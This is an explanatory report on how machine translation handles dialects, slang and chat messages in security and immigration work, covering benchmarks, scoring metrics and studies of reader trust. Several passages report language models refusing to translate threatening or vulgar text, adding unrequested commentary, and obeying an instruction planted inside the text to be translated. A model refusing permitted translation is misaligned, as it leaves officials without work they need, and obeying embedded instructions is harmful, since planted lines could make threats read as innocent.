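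Writers also mix languages within a sentence. The French message about Aloïs ends "Tu as tout whippin", meaning "you're mixing everything up". DeepSeek V4 Pro left "whippin" untranslated, while Gemini 2.5 Flash translated the phrase as "You've gone crazy."

A keyword search may pull one message out of a long conversation, and the meaning of that message can depend on the parts left out. *CULTURE-CMT* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses a Chinese comment whose writer says they can watch everyone except "Ziwei", who has no fighting spirit. Without context, the name suggests a character in a well-known television drama. But the comment appeared under a post about the Rome Masters, where "Ziwei" is a nickname for the tennis player Alexander Zverev. The television reading would not help an investigator trying to identify the people in a chat.

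### Detours through English and through transcripts

If a system translates from Arabic into Hebrew by way of English, the second step receives only the English and can't recover anything the first step dropped. Arabic and Hebrew both have different words for "you" depending on whether the speaker addresses a man, a woman or a group, but modern standard English has only one. A threat against a group can therefore reach the Hebrew reader as a threat against a single man.

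Translating through English can add meanings as well as remove them. Suppose an Arabic message announces a labour strike. The English word "strike" is correct, but it can also mean an attack, and the software that translates the English into Hebrew has to select one meaning without access to the Arabic. If it selects "attack", someone who checks each step separately might still find no error.

When a word has more than one possible translation, software tends to choose the common form, even when the sentence calls for another. Zouhar and colleagues tested leading systems on an English sentence about two nurses who share the men's 100-metre world record, and every system used the feminine Czech word for "nurse".

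English can influence a translation even when the software doesn't translate through English. Language models are often trained on far more English than any other language, and *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs* (2026) reviews evidence that they lean towards English senses of words. For instance, a model might read the German word *Angel*, which means a fishing rod, as the English word "angel". The paper also notes that older neural translation systems failed on 40 to 50 percent of a set of ambiguous cases. Large language models have since done much better on similar tests.

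Voice messages and phone calls add another step, because most systems turn speech into text before translating it. Any words that the transcription software mishears or invents then pass into the translation. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) reported that OpenAI's Whisper had inserted phrases that nobody spoke, some of them violent, into about 1 percent of the transcripts examined. The paper tested an earlier version of the software, but the mechanism is the same as in the Panama Papers example. Where the audio is faint or silent, the model continues with words that are common in text.

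An invented sentence in a transcript is particularly hard to catch later. The translation software may translate it accurately. A linguist who compares the translation with the transcript will then find no mistake, and only someone who plays the recording will discover that nobody said the sentence.

### What language models have changed

Language models are now much better than dedicated translation systems at slang, idiom and context. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed about 40 percent of the hardest text examples in the Last Translation Benchmark, while Google Translate passed about 2 percent. The comparison is reasonably fair because contributors had tried to make both systems fail.

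Language models could mostly produce the right translation when told what the trap was, but they usually failed to detect it themselves. When Zouhar and colleagues gave them rules describing the trap in each example, the average pass rate rose from 7 to 90 percent. Rules that the models generated themselves raised it only to 13 percent. An official who cannot read the original message is unlikely to be able to point out the trap.

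Giving the software the surrounding conversation helps it translate accurately too, and an official can do that without knowing the language. Wu and colleagues translated 572 Chinese comments with and without the posts and replies around them. With that context, the share of translations that failed to convey the meaning fell from 30 to 22 percent in one configuration of GLM-5.2. Most other models also improved, though Gemini 3.1 Pro's failure rate stayed the same in its reasoning mode. Comments that required both context and a knowledge of slang remained the hardest to translate. The scores came from an automatic judge that agreed with human annotators only 77 percent of the time on whether a translation worked, so small differences between models mean little.

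These gains come with failures that older systems rarely had. One is smoothing, in which newer tools produce whatever wording reads most easily. The GDELT Project contrasts these tools with the human translators who long served American and British intelligence, and who kept the stiff, deliberate wording of official statements because the difference between "no" and "never" could matter. If a threat is written in an oddly formal style, the translation may drop the formality, which is a clue to who wrote it.

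It is less clear whether language models also soften abuse and threats. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) used specially chosen examples and human review to preserve harmful expressions when translating Singapore's colloquial English. This retained more of them, which suggests that ordinary prompting loses some. However, *Omnilingual MT* (2026) concludes that both its own systems and the competitors it tested reliably preserve how toxic a text is. But its test looks for toxicity added in translation, so it would miss a death threat translated as a mild complaint.

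Refusal to translate is better established, and it affects the messages that a threat reviewer most needs to read. Vasileva and Sim saw models decline to translate vulgar or threatening language. One model apologised for the profanity in a complaint about a file that wouldn't open and offered to translate a politer version. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) found that safety-trained language models refused to translate toxic text often enough to limit what a toxicity filter could catch, and that further training on translation reduced the refusals. OpenAI's content filters also blocked some harmless sentences about the pandemic that Bansal and colleagues submitted.

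Asked to translate "what's your name?" from Sandawe, a language of Tanzania, into Arabic, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined and recommended a linguist. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a question about whether someone had seen the rabbit. The refusal is much more useful because it doesn't mislead the official, but only if the official sees it. The agency's software might instead record it as a blank and move on to the next message.

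Language models also add explanations when they should only translate. Asked to put "1/3" into Japanese, one model that Vasileva and Sim observed replied that a fraction needed no translation and then offered a way to write it out. Human translators add explanations too, and a note on an unfamiliar custom could help an official. But if the note is not clearly separated from the translation, the official may not be able to tell which words are the author's.

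Some language models follow instructions inside the message they are translating. In one example from the Last Translation Benchmark, the models were told to translate a text into French, but the text began with a bracketed correction saying the target language should be Japanese. Most language models translated the rest into Japanese, while Google Translate put the whole text into French. That example is harmless, but someone who expects officials to use machine translation on his messages could add a line telling the software to make them sound innocent.

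## Error rates for dialects, slang and chat messages

Researchers have often tested how well software translates informal messages, but it is hard to estimate from their results how often it will make errors on messages from a seized phone. Most studies report average scores, and many test translation into a dialect, while officials need translation out of it. Current systems seem to translate simple, clean sentences in Arabic dialect into good English. Translations of real posts and chats were much worse, though those tests mostly used older systems. The published scores do not show how often software mistranslates a harmless message as a threat.

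### How researchers score translations

Most automatic scores compare the software's translation with a reference, which is a translation of the same text by a person. The best-known score, BLEU, counts how many of the software's words also appear in the reference, and does the same for its runs of two, three and four words. This gives four proportions, p₁ to p₄, which BLEU combines as follows:

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

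B is a penalty for translations that are too short. It equals 1 if the translation is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the translation. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

If the reference translation is "I will not hurt them when they come home tonight" and the software drops only the word "not", its output has a BLEU score of about 72, which is extremely high. All nine of its words appear in the reference, as do seven of its eight pairs of neighbouring words, five of its seven three-word sequences and four of its six four-word sequences. A faithful paraphrase, "I am not going to harm them once they return this evening", scores zero because it shares no pair of neighbouring words with the reference. Researchers normally calculate BLEU over a whole test set, which partly evens out such distortions,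 but the score still measures shared wording and gives no extra weight to "not".

Other overlap scores are less strict. chrF compares runs of characters, so a word with a different ending or spelling earns partial credit. METEOR gives credit for synonyms and for words with the same stem. Learned scores such as COMET use a neural network to estimate how good a translation is. They can give proper credit for a paraphrase, but they are less dependable on kinds of language that were rare in their training data. Jon, Bondok and Bojar (2026), in *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation*, found that COMET scored standard Arabic higher even when the task was to write in a dialect, and so penalised correct answers. This fault matters less when the translation is in English, though a score that uses the original text could still be wrong if the network misinterprets the dialect.

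People can also judge translations directly, and *Remedy* (2025) describes two common methods. In direct assessment, crowdsourced raters give each translation a single score from 0 to 100. In the Multidimensional Quality Metric (MQM), professional translators mark individual errors, which makes it more reliable for good translations. MQM is also more useful to an agency, because someone can check the errors for any that could have led to an arrest.

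The methods do not always rank the same system first. *The Devil is in the Details* (Osorio, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) compared four tools on United Nations documents. For Arabic into English, BLEU, METEOR and a third score ranked DeepL first, but COMET ranked an open system called OPUS first. The field's main annual contest, run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), relies on human judges for its official results. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) gave an early ranking based on automatic scores and warned that it might favour systems that produce several translations and use a scoring method to pick one. Such a system selects wording that scores well, which may not be the most accurate wording.

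Even when people score translations carefully, the average can hide many errors. Jon and colleagues had people check 100 sentences that four models had translated from English into Egyptian Arabic. Jais-2-70B, a model specialised in Arabic, averaged 94.6 out of 100 for accuracy, and Cohere's Command R averaged 93.4. Despite the similar averages, the reviewers found 10 mistranslations in the output of Jais and 24 in that of Command R, plus one invented translation in each. Most errors in such a test are harmless, but an average doesn't show which ones are harmful.

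Dangerous errors may also be too rare for a test to catch. If a test of 500 messages finds no harmless message mistranslated as a threat, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6 percent (three divided by the number of messages tested, a rule of thumb for 95 percent confidence). At that rate, a search warrant return of 180,000 messages, the size that the FBI's director mentioned, would contain more than 1,000 false threats. The true figure might be far lower, but a test of 500 messages could not show that.

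### Translation out of Arabic dialects

In the most recent of these tests, published in November 2026, Jon and colleagues had more than a dozen language models translate sentences into English from 15 Arabic dialects and standard Arabic. The sentences came from a collection called MADAR. They did not tell the models which dialect each sentence was in, which is realistic because an official may not know either. Most of the models produced high-quality English from dialect, and Jais-2-70B scored best on every test set.

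This result is encouraging for reviewers, but the test sentences were easy. MADAR consists largely of travel phrases averaging about six words, such as a question about the price of breakfast. Jon and colleagues also warn that the test sentences may have been in the models' training data, which would inflate the scores.

Their results for translation from English into dialect are much worse, but they are a poor measure of how well the software understands dialect. GPT-4.1 mini's BLEU score was 23.6 for Egyptian and only 7.6 for Tunisian. Scores are low partly because dialects have no standard spelling, so a correct translation may share few words with the reference translation. The software may also convey the meaning in the wrong variety of Arabic, a fault that officials reading translations into English would never encounter. EuroLLM-9B scored 93.0 for accuracy in the Egyptian check but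 36.4 for its dialect, because it mostly wrote standard Arabic.

Some prominent evaluations do not test translation from dialect into the language the official reads. *AlexandriaX 2026* (El Mekki, Elmadany and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 13 teams submitted systems for dialectal Arabic. The tasks were to translate English conversations into 13 Arabic varieties, translate banking questions from one variety to another, and locate errors in dialect translations of English sentences. None involved translating a dialect into English.

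The data for the English conversations came from a larger project, *Alexandria* (El Mekki, Magdy and colleagues, 2026), which tested translation both into and out of English. *Alexandria* collected 107,000 turns of conversation from 13 Arab countries, on subjects from farming to health care, and used part of the collection to test 24 language models. The models were consistently better at translating dialect into English than English into dialect. They did best on Egyptian and on Levantine dialects such as Syrian and Lebanese. North African dialects were harder, and Mauritanian was the hardest. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did best in both directions. Letting a model reason before it answered usually did not help, and it improved Gemini 3 Flash's translations into English by only about 0.4 points on a version of BLEU.

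The ranking of dialects is probably more reliable than the scores themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the conversations in English, and native speakers translated them into their own dialects. In the dialect-to-English test, the models were therefore reconstructing tidy sentences written by a language model, whereas real messages have typing errors, private jokes and half-finished thoughts. The test may also have favoured the Gemini models, because translations scored higher when their wording matched the reference, which a Gemini model wrote. The models also had information about the country, the subject and who was speaking to whom, which an agency's software may lack.

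El Mekki and colleagues also had native speakers rate how much of the meaning the translations kept, but only for translation into the dialects. On a five-point scale, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 4.73 for Moroccan and 3.21 for Tunisian. It's hard to say how much of that gap comes from the software, because Tunisian had only one rater. Jordanian also had only one, who gave five of the six systems a perfect average.

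Tests on messages that people really wrote are fewer and older. *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Models Using Human-Translated Social Media Posts* (Al Amer, Lee and Smith, 2025) tested three systems on 500 Arabic posts about disasters from X, formerly Twitter. Human translators translated each post into English as a reference and also rewrote it in standard Arabic. The systems then translated both Arabic versions into English. The table gives their scores out of 100.

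| System | BLEU, original post | BLEU, standard Arabic | METEOR, original post | METEOR, standard Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 17.7 | 26.3 | 40.7 | 51.0 |
| MarianMT | 17.1 | 26.2 | 41.1 | 52.6 |
| Facebook M2M100 | 12.9 | 21.5 | 34.4 | 48.0 |

Rewriting the posts raised BLEU by about 9 points and METEOR by about 12. This comparison is especially useful because only the wording changed, not the events, the writers or the intended meaning. Still, dialect may not account for the whole difference, because a person who rewrites a careless post will also correct its spelling and clarify ambiguous phrases, which makes the post easier to translate. The three systems are also weaker than current language models, so the gap may have narrowed.

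Al Amer and colleagues also found that the English translations from Google Translate and MarianMT shared more wording with each other than either did with the human translation. An official who checks one program against another may therefore find that they agree on a phrase a human translator would not have chosen.

In the test that most resembles reviewing a seized phone, *Arabizi vs LLMs*, Al Almaoui, Bouillon and Hengchen (2025) asked 31 people from Lebanon, Egypt and Algeria to share private WhatsApp conversations written in Arabizi (Arabic in Latin letters). The chats yielded 671 segments averaging about five words. Seven language models translated the segments into English and standard Arabic, using prompts that named the dialect. GPT-4o's BLEU score for English was 17.4. It rose to 20.2 with one worked example in the prompt, but further examples did not help.

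Averaged over the models, BLEU was 9.65 for Egyptian, 7.52 for Lebanese and 4.24 for Algerian, whose speakers mix in Berber, French and Spanish. COMET scores were much closer, at 0.67, 0.65 and 0.63 on a scale where 1 is roughly the top. An agency that looked only at COMET might conclude that the software handled Algerian chats nearly as well as Egyptian ones. BLEU probably exaggerates the difference, since changing one word in a five-word message breaks most of the runs of words it counts. Two professional translators also rated how much meaning each English translation kept, but their agreement was between 0.33 and 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so their ratings do not entirely settle how large the difference is.

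The most worrying errors came from an earlier and smaller Jais model, designed for Arabic and English. It often made neutral messages sound angry, and some of its translations contained violence that was not in the original. The same kind of mistake led to the arrest in Beitar Illit. Al Almaoui and colleagues give these errors as examples but do not say how many messages they affected. The newer Jais model that came first in Jon and colleagues' test may well be free of this problem, but that test used travel phrases in Arabic script, which would not show whether it is.

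### Persian, Pashto, Tigrinya and other languages

The Arabic results can't be applied to other languages common in asylum and security work, such as Persian, Dari, Pashto, Tigrinya, Somali and Urdu. Each has its own slang and training text, so a system that does well in one may do badly in another.

Human ratings of translations are scarce for languages with little training data. *When LLMs Struggle* (2025), a study of how to score translations without a reference, found direct assessment ratings for only eight such language pairs. Automatic scores are easier to obtain, but *Benchmarking Machine Translation on Chinese Social Media Texts* notes that the large test collections used for them, such as FLORES and those from WMT, consist mostly of news, encyclopaedia articles and other edited text. A high score on an Urdu encyclopaedia article would be weak evidence of how well a system translates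 an Urdu group chat. In Al Amer and colleagues' test, the same three systems' BLEU scores were about a third lower on the posts as written than on standard Arabic, but the loss may be different in Urdu.

Individual examples of errors are easier to find than error rates. ProPublica's test of tweets and Gemini's translation of a Dinka sentence about soap into one about killing people show that serious errors happen, but not how often. In a study closer to an official's work, Martindale and Carpuat measured how accurately intelligence analysts judged machine-translated Persian comments.

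An agency could produce a usable error rate itself by running a random sample of messages from its own closed cases in one language, such as Pashto, through the software it uses. A language-qualified reader would compare each translation with the original and count separately the harmless messages that became alarming and the alarming ones that became harmless. The sample should include messages that nobody flagged, because alarming messages that were translated as harmless would rarely be flagged. If the reader found neither kind of error in 3,000 messages, the agency could be fairly confident that the rate was below one in 1,000. Without a test like this for a given language, the agency has no usable error rate for messages in that language, however good the vendor's average score may be.

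### Slang and tone on social media

A high average score can hide poor handling of slang. The Chinese social media benchmark measured both overall quality and slang. The researchers scored each whole translation with XCOMET, a newer relative of COMET. For slang, they had GPT-5 list the slang and newly coined words in each post, with several acceptable translations of each, and human annotators removed the invalid ones. A system got credit for a term if its translation contained one of the acceptable versions or something spelled very similarly.

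An official who chooses translation software by its overall XCOMET score may get a system that handles slang worse than a lower-scoring one. GPT-4o had the highest average score, 85.5, with GPT-5 just behind at 85.3, but GPT-4o translated only 65 percent of the slang acceptably, compared with 78 percent for GPT-5. Hunyuan-MT, a model built for translation, scored 83.7 on XCOMET and Google Translate scored 81.9, but Hunyuan-MT translated slightly less of the slang acceptably, 52 percent compared with 54 percent.

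These figures are for translation into Spanish, French, Japanese, Korean and Russian, and results for English could be better. GPT-5 may have had an advantage because it had suggested many of the translations that counted as correct. A good translation could also be counted as wrong if its wording was not on the list of accepted answers. Still, the best system apparently failed to convey more than one slang term in five.

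Warning GPT-4o to expect slang raised its success rate slightly, from 65 to 67 percent. An official can add such a warning without knowing any Chinese, but the gain was far smaller than the one Zouhar and colleagues got by naming the specific trap.

Tone was harder to preserve. The benchmark includes short, emotional comments, and a language model rated each translation out of five stars for how well it kept the original's tone and style. GPT-5 averaged 3.7 and Google Translate 3.2. Asking the models to preserve tone made almost no difference. Short comments contain few other clues to what the writer meant, so an official reading "I'll kill you" in a message between two friends may depend on tone to recognise a joke.

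### Judging sentiment and conflict from a translation

Researchers can test whether a translation keeps the overall impression a message gives by labeling the original messages and their translations separately, then comparing the labels.

*How Translation Alters Sentiment* (Mohammad, Salameh and Kiritchenko, 2016) tested whether Arabic social media posts keep their sentiment when translated into English. Arabic speakers labelled the posts as positive, negative or neutral, and English speakers labelled the translations. Translation made it significantly harder for people to recover the original sentiment. It affected sentiment software less, and English software run on the translations did about as well as Arabic software run on the originals. Machine translation has improved a lot since then, so the size of the loss is out of date. But translation may still affect people more than software,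 so a translation good enough for a classifier may not be good enough for an official.

Later work also suggests that general sentiment can survive a poor translation. *ADOR* (2025) examined hotel reviews machine-translated into several Arabic dialects. The translations mostly kept the reviewer's opinion and the aspect of the hotel it concerned, but their overall faithfulness varied, and people had to correct more than 95 percent of those in Saudi Arabic. A translation can get the furniture wrong, for example, and still convey a complaint about a dirty room. Because the reviews were translated into dialects, the correction rate does not apply to an official reading English.

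However, sentiment is a rough substitute for threat, because most angry messages threaten nobody and a cheerful message can announce an attack. A translation that turned "I'll see them tomorrow" into "I'll get them tomorrow" could change how the police respond without changing the sentiment label.

Machine translation can help software that works better in English than in other languages. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025) tested language models on questions in Arabic dialects and found that, on average, they answered better when the questions were first machine-translated into English. Translating the English into standard Arabic introduced further errors. The improvement shows that the English translations usually kept enough of a question for the model to answer it. But a model that answers well in English may still answer a clumsily translated question correctly, whereas an investigator has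 to work out what the writer meant from the message itself.

The most relevant study for security work, by Osorio and colleagues, used 11,326 sentences from UN Security Council documents about human rights, the protection of civilians and terrorism. Professional UN translators had produced matching versions in English, Spanish and Arabic. Annotators had marked whether each sentence concerned political conflict or cooperation, and whether that was verbal or material. The researchers then machine-translated the sentences and trained versions of ConfliBERT, a language model specialised in political conflict, to predict the annotators' labels from either the professional text or the machine translation.

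Results are given as F1 scores, which are high only when a classifier finds most of the relevant sentences and raises few false alarms. For verbal conflict, the category closest to a threat, the Arabic classifier scored 0.833 on the original text. The English classifier scored 0.867 on Google's translation and 0.866 on the professional translation. Machine-translated text also gave slightly better results than professionally translated text in several other tests, but the professional translation scored slightly higher when the task was to decide whether a sentence was relevant at all.

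Osorio and colleagues found that machine translation into English or Arabic reduced the variety of vocabulary and removed many uncommon words, including subject-specific terms. Their analysis suggests that the simpler text was easier to classify, so the classification results are not evidence that the machine translations were more accurate. The translation tools that ranked highest on BLEU or COMET also rarely gave the best classification results, so quality scores were a poor guide even to this limited task.

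The material was also very favourable, in ways that a chat in Moroccan slang would not be. Diplomats write in complete, formal sentences, and the translation systems were probably trained on UN documents, as OPUS certainly was. The classifiers were trained and tested on the same kind of text, and Osorio and colleagues caution that a classifier trained on one tool's simplified output may do worse on another tool's.

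Losing uncommon words also affects officials more than it affects classifiers. If the software replaces the name of a particular rocket launcher with "weapon", a classifier can still correctly label the sentence as material conflict. But an analyst needs the name to work out what the speaker owns and whether it could have been used in a particular attack.

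## What readers notice when they cannot read the original

People who cannot read the original message tend to judge a translation by how natural it sounds and how believable its content is. In experiments, they often missed mistranslations that read smoothly, and their confidence did not noticeably drop when the translation misled them. Most participants were members of the public, students or translators, so the results apply only partly to a trained official deciding whether to arrest someone.

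### Why a wrong meaning may leave no trace

Suppose two men write messages in a language that an official can't read. One writes that he will greet the neighbours tomorrow, the other that he will hurt them, and the software translates both messages as "I will hurt the neighbours tomorrow." Only the second translation is correct, but the official sees the same sentence in both files. Any test that uses only that sentence, such as whether its grammar or tone seems odd, must give the same result for both men, so it will be wrong about one of them however carefully the official reads.

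Gain and colleagues argue more generally that adequacy is a relation between the translation and the original, so nobody can judge it by looking at only one of them. They were criticizing software that scores translations without consulting the original. But their argument depends only on what the evaluator can see, so it should also apply to a person, such as a police officer.

Officials can usually check a translated sentence against what they know about the world. Hardly anyone writes that his son is a vending machine, so when a translation says this, the software has almost certainly made a mistake. Strange content is therefore evidence of an error even when the grammar is perfect. By the same reasoning, a threat should raise some doubt about the translation, since very few messages contain one. But a threat doesn't look absurd, and officials who search messages for threats expect to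 find some, so they are much less likely to notice a mistranslation that reads as a threat than one that reads as nonsense.

### Trust after a clumsy or misleading translation

*Fluency Over Adequacy* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2018) reports a pilot survey that tested whether American adults lose more trust in translation software after clumsy output or after wrong output. Each participant read five translated news passages, supposedly from one system. All participants saw the same good translations except in fourth place, where 29 people saw another good translation, 32 saw a clumsy one, and 28 saw a smooth one with the wrong meaning. They rated their trust after each passage, then read a human translation of it and reported whether their trust had changed.

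Average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the clumsy passage and recovered as soon as a good one followed. After the misleading passage it fell by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change in the group that saw only good translations. The researchers had expected the misleading passage to reduce trust more than the clumsy one. In an earlier study of face-recognition software, people had lost more trust after accepting a wrong suggestion than after rejecting one.

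Even reading the human translation did not clearly change participants' trust in the misleading passage, which averaged 3.00 before and 3.11 afterwards. Participants may not have compared the two versions closely, and Martindale and Carpuat did not check whether they had understood the human one.

The pilot used only one clumsy passage and one misleading one. The clumsy passage was so hard to follow that half of the otherwise attentive readers got a simple question about it wrong. Trust also dipped in all three groups after the third passage, which raters had judged good but participants seem to have found confusing. Readers may therefore have been reacting to how hard a passage was to understand rather than to bad grammar itself.

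Unlike officials, participants also had nothing to lose by trusting a bad translation. Officials would presumably take more notice of a human translation that contradicted the software, but they often use machine translation because they have no human one, so they could rarely make the comparison.

Trusting a smooth translation is usually reasonable. Among 43,911 machine-translated segments from a 2016 contest, Martindale and Carpuat counted 434, or about 1 percent, that were fluent but inadequate. Someone who believed every fluent sentence in those news stories would seldom have been badly misled. The same trust is riskier with flagged messages, because a mistranslation that creates a threat is much more likely to trigger a flag than other mistranslations are.

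### What makes a translation believable

A translation's believability is how likely it seems to match the original, as judged by a reader who does not know the original language. In *Machine Translation Believability*, Martindale, Duh and Carpuat (2021) measured it with 63 salaried translators. The researchers took human translations of TED talks into Arabic, Farsi and Korean and machine-translated them back into English. For each passage, the translators first saw only the English and rated its fluency and how far they agreed that its meaning probably matched the original. They then saw the foreign text and rated the translation's adequacy.

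Fluency and believability had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean that the two ratings always rise and fall together. Readers rated 93 percent of the fluent segments as believable, but only 10 percent of the disfluent ones. (A segment counted as fluent, believable or adequate if its score was above average, so these figures compare the segments with each other and do not measure absolute belief.)

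In the exceptions, readers used common sense to judge whether a fluent translation was believable. "We need a human body. we should eat it" was fluent but not believable, and it was wrong. "I am the emperor of orange" was also fluent but not believable, yet it was an adequate translation of what the speaker had said. "This is my lady" was inadequate, but readers found it fluent and believable because nothing about such a bland sentence would make them suspicious.

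The correlation between believability and adequacy was 0.73, so on this material the impressions of readers without the original were a fairly good guide to which translations were accurate. However, about 22 percent of the inadequate translations were believable, ranging from 19 percent for Farsi to 26 percent for Arabic.

Fluency has probably become a less useful guide since then. The systems were uneven, particularly the Korean one, so many of the bad translations also looked bad. When nearly all translations are fluent, readers can't use fluency to tell the good ones from the bad. There is a hint of this in the results for Arabic, which had the most training data and the highest overall quality but also the largest share of believable errors. The pattern isn't consistent, though, because Korean had the least training data but a larger share of believable errors than Farsi.

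The translators also had advantages over a reviewer who doesn't know the language. They may have recognised a literally translated idiom or guessed which word the software had confused. They also saw the original after each passage, so they could learn how often their impressions were right, which an official who never sees a correct translation can't do.

### The museum experiment

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, tested whether people make worse decisions when a translation misleads them. They recruited visitors at Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C., and asked them to help a fictional Spanish speaker find a lost item by retracing her steps through the building. Each of four Spanish messages described a place where she had been. Visitors saw each message beside an English translation and rated the translation as correct, unclear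 or problematic. They then chose which of two pictures showed the place, rated their confidence in the choice, and learned whether it was correct.

The first and last translations were correct. The two in between had errors, and the kind of error depended on the visitor's randomly assigned group. One group saw clumsy English that did not affect the choice, such as "a bristle instrument" for a string instrument. Another saw translations with the wrong meaning, which also did not affect the choice.

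The remaining group saw mistranslations that pointed to the wrong picture. In one message, the woman wrote that she had stepped on letters and signs from many languages, but the English had "write" instead of "stepped on". The correct picture showed characters on the floor near a lift, and the wrong one showed sticky notes on which people could write a favourite foreign word.

The analysis covered 452 visitors, and the results depended heavily on how much Spanish they knew.

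| Knowledge of Spanish | Visitors | Noticed clumsy wording | Noticed a wrong meaning | Chose worse when the error affected the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | No | No | Yes |
| Some | 353 | Yes | No | Yes |
| High | 36 | Yes | Yes | No |

When a translation gave a wrong meaning that affected the choice, visitors' odds of choosing correctly fell to about a ninth of what they were with a correct translation (the coefficient in the statistical model was −2.18, and e^−2.18 ≈ 0.11). Someone with a 90 percent chance of choosing correctly would drop to about 50 percent. This figure is only a rough guide because the effect varied with knowledge of Spanish.

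The visitors who knew some Spanish are perhaps the most relevant to a police force. They noticed clumsy wording but were no better than visitors who knew none at noticing when the meaning was wrong. An officer who took a language course years ago may likewise believe they can check a translation when they can't.

Visitors who knew no Spanish missed even the clumsy wording, which is surprising because English speakers who knew no Spanish had noticed it when Xiao and colleagues prepared the materials. Those earlier raters judged only whether the English was fluent, whereas visitors judged whether the translation was right. A visitor may have found "bristle instrument" odd and assumed the Spanish was odd too. Officials reading translated slang or dialect have the same difficulty, since a strange phrase may come from the author or from the software.

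However, this group had only 63 visitors, about 21 for each of the three kinds of error, and a test that small could easily miss a modest ability to notice errors.

### Relying on a translation for lack of an alternative

Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who didn't know Spanish relied on bad translations mainly because they couldn't assess them, not because they were convinced the translations were right. Visitors with less Spanish were less confident in their choices overall, which doesn't suggest that they trusted the software blindly. But the kind of error had no significant effect on anyone's confidence. They doubted good and bad translations alike, so their doubts didn't help them decide which ones to disregard.

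After the task, visitors reported whether they had judged the translations by intuition, comparing the Spanish with the English, or using their knowledge of Spanish. Those who saw errors that affected their choices were more likely to report comparing the two texts, but comparing them didn't keep people who knew little Spanish from choosing the wrong picture.

A general warning that translation software makes mistakes does little for readers who already have doubts but can't tell which sentences to question. It might solve much of the problem if readers trusted bad translations because they thought the software was reliable.

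The task may exaggerate how often people rely on a translation they doubt. Visitors had to choose one of two pictures and could not ask for a better translation. When the only evidence they could read pointed to the sticky notes, choosing that picture was reasonable even if they suspected an error. Officials can often wait or call a translator, so the experiment best resembles the case of an official with a deadline and no translator. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that visitors had almost nothing at stake, and warn against generalising too far from the experiment.

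Learning that they had chosen wrongly affected visitors a little. Their average willingness to use the tool again, on a five-point scale, was 2.90 after errors that affected the choice, 3.00 after wrong meanings that did not, and 2.81 after clumsy wording. Visitors found out about their mistakes within seconds, but an official who refuses a visa over a mistranslation may never find out.

### Readers who misunderstand but are not unsure

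Readers who know they have not understood a sentence can ask about it. In *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging*, Ayvazyan, Hao and Pym (2026) gave students ChatGPT translations of earthquake instructions, without the English original, and asked what particular phrases meant. The questions generally allowed "not sure" as an answer. Fifty-five students in Spain read a Spanish version, and just over 60 in Australia read a Chinese one.

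One instruction warned people not to use a doorway unless it was strong and close by. The Spanish version used *puerta* for "doorway", which usually means the door itself. Only 44 percent of the readers understood that the warning was about sheltering under a door frame. Another 46 percent chose a wrong meaning, such as not opening a door, and 10 percent were not sure.

Another instruction told drivers to "proceed cautiously" once the shaking had stopped. Of those who read the Spanish version, 73 percent thought it meant they should remain cautious, not that they should drive on. The Spanish wording is arguably an acceptable but ambiguous translation, yet only 2 percent of readers were unsure what it meant.

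Readers sometimes used context to understand a poor translation. The Chinese version of the earthquake text used a verb for "cover" that, in war and war games, commonly means to provide covering fire. Yet 94 percent of readers correctly understood that they should shelter under something, presumably because they knew the topic. An official who reads "cover me" in a file about an armed group has context that suggests the military meaning, whether or not the author intended it.

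The error rates are a poor guide to ordinary text, because Ayvazyan and colleagues selected passages that ChatGPT had translated badly and cut much of the rest. The translations also date from October 2024, and by April 2025 ChatGPT no longer made some of the errors. But the readers' reluctance to answer "not sure" is human behavior, so it is less likely to change as the software improves.

### When readers can see the original too

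Showing the original beside the translation does little for readers who don't know the original language, and it may help even those who do less than expected. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 306 people English passages that a system had supposedly translated into Chinese and back, so participants could read both the original and the final version.

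The researchers had prepared the final versions in advance. ChatGPT wrote easy-to-read versions, and a researcher then made more faithful ones by restoring content that ChatGPT had simplified or left out. Each participant saw either the easy versions or the more faithful ones. Some read simple stories, and others read passages from the *Meditations* of the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius.

Readers of the simple stories rated the faithful versions 0.584 points higher than the easy ones on a seven-point scale of translation quality. For the *Meditations*, the difference was only 0.018 points, and both averaged about 5.2, where 5 meant "good". Yet the easy versions of those passages had lost much more of the original. On a scale from 0 to 1, their overlap with the original's main vocabulary was 0.14, compared with 0.45 for the faithful versions.

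Readers gave only one overall rating, so they may have noticed the missing content and still liked the easy version for its clarity. Mao and colleagues also used only two passages of each type. They collected ratings for the easy and faithful versions in separate periods, so some of the difference in ratings could come from who took part and when.

These participants could read the original, so the experiment is more relevant to language-qualified readers who check translations than to officials who cannot read the original. A bilingual colleague who skims a difficult message beside its translation and reports that it looks fine may have missed a lot. This could have happened to the person who at first approved the translation about a launcher grip, when the speakers may have meant a payment.

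The students in Spain had similar trouble. When Ayvazyan and colleagues later gave them the English instructions and asked them to revise the translation, only 13 percent changed the phrase with *puerta*. Most had misunderstood the phrase on first reading and probably still saw nothing wrong with it.

Even software that receives the original may make little use of it. Gain and colleagues took good translations and gave COMET, the scoring software, an unrelated original for each one. The average score fell by 0.04. When they kept the right original but replaced the human reference translation with an unrelated one, the average fell by 0.44.

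### Trained officials and higher stakes

An official has more training than a museum visitor and more reason to be careful. Officials may therefore study a translation for longer, but this won't help them find an error that isn't visible in the English. Higher stakes are more likely to change how often they ask for a translator than whether they notice such errors.

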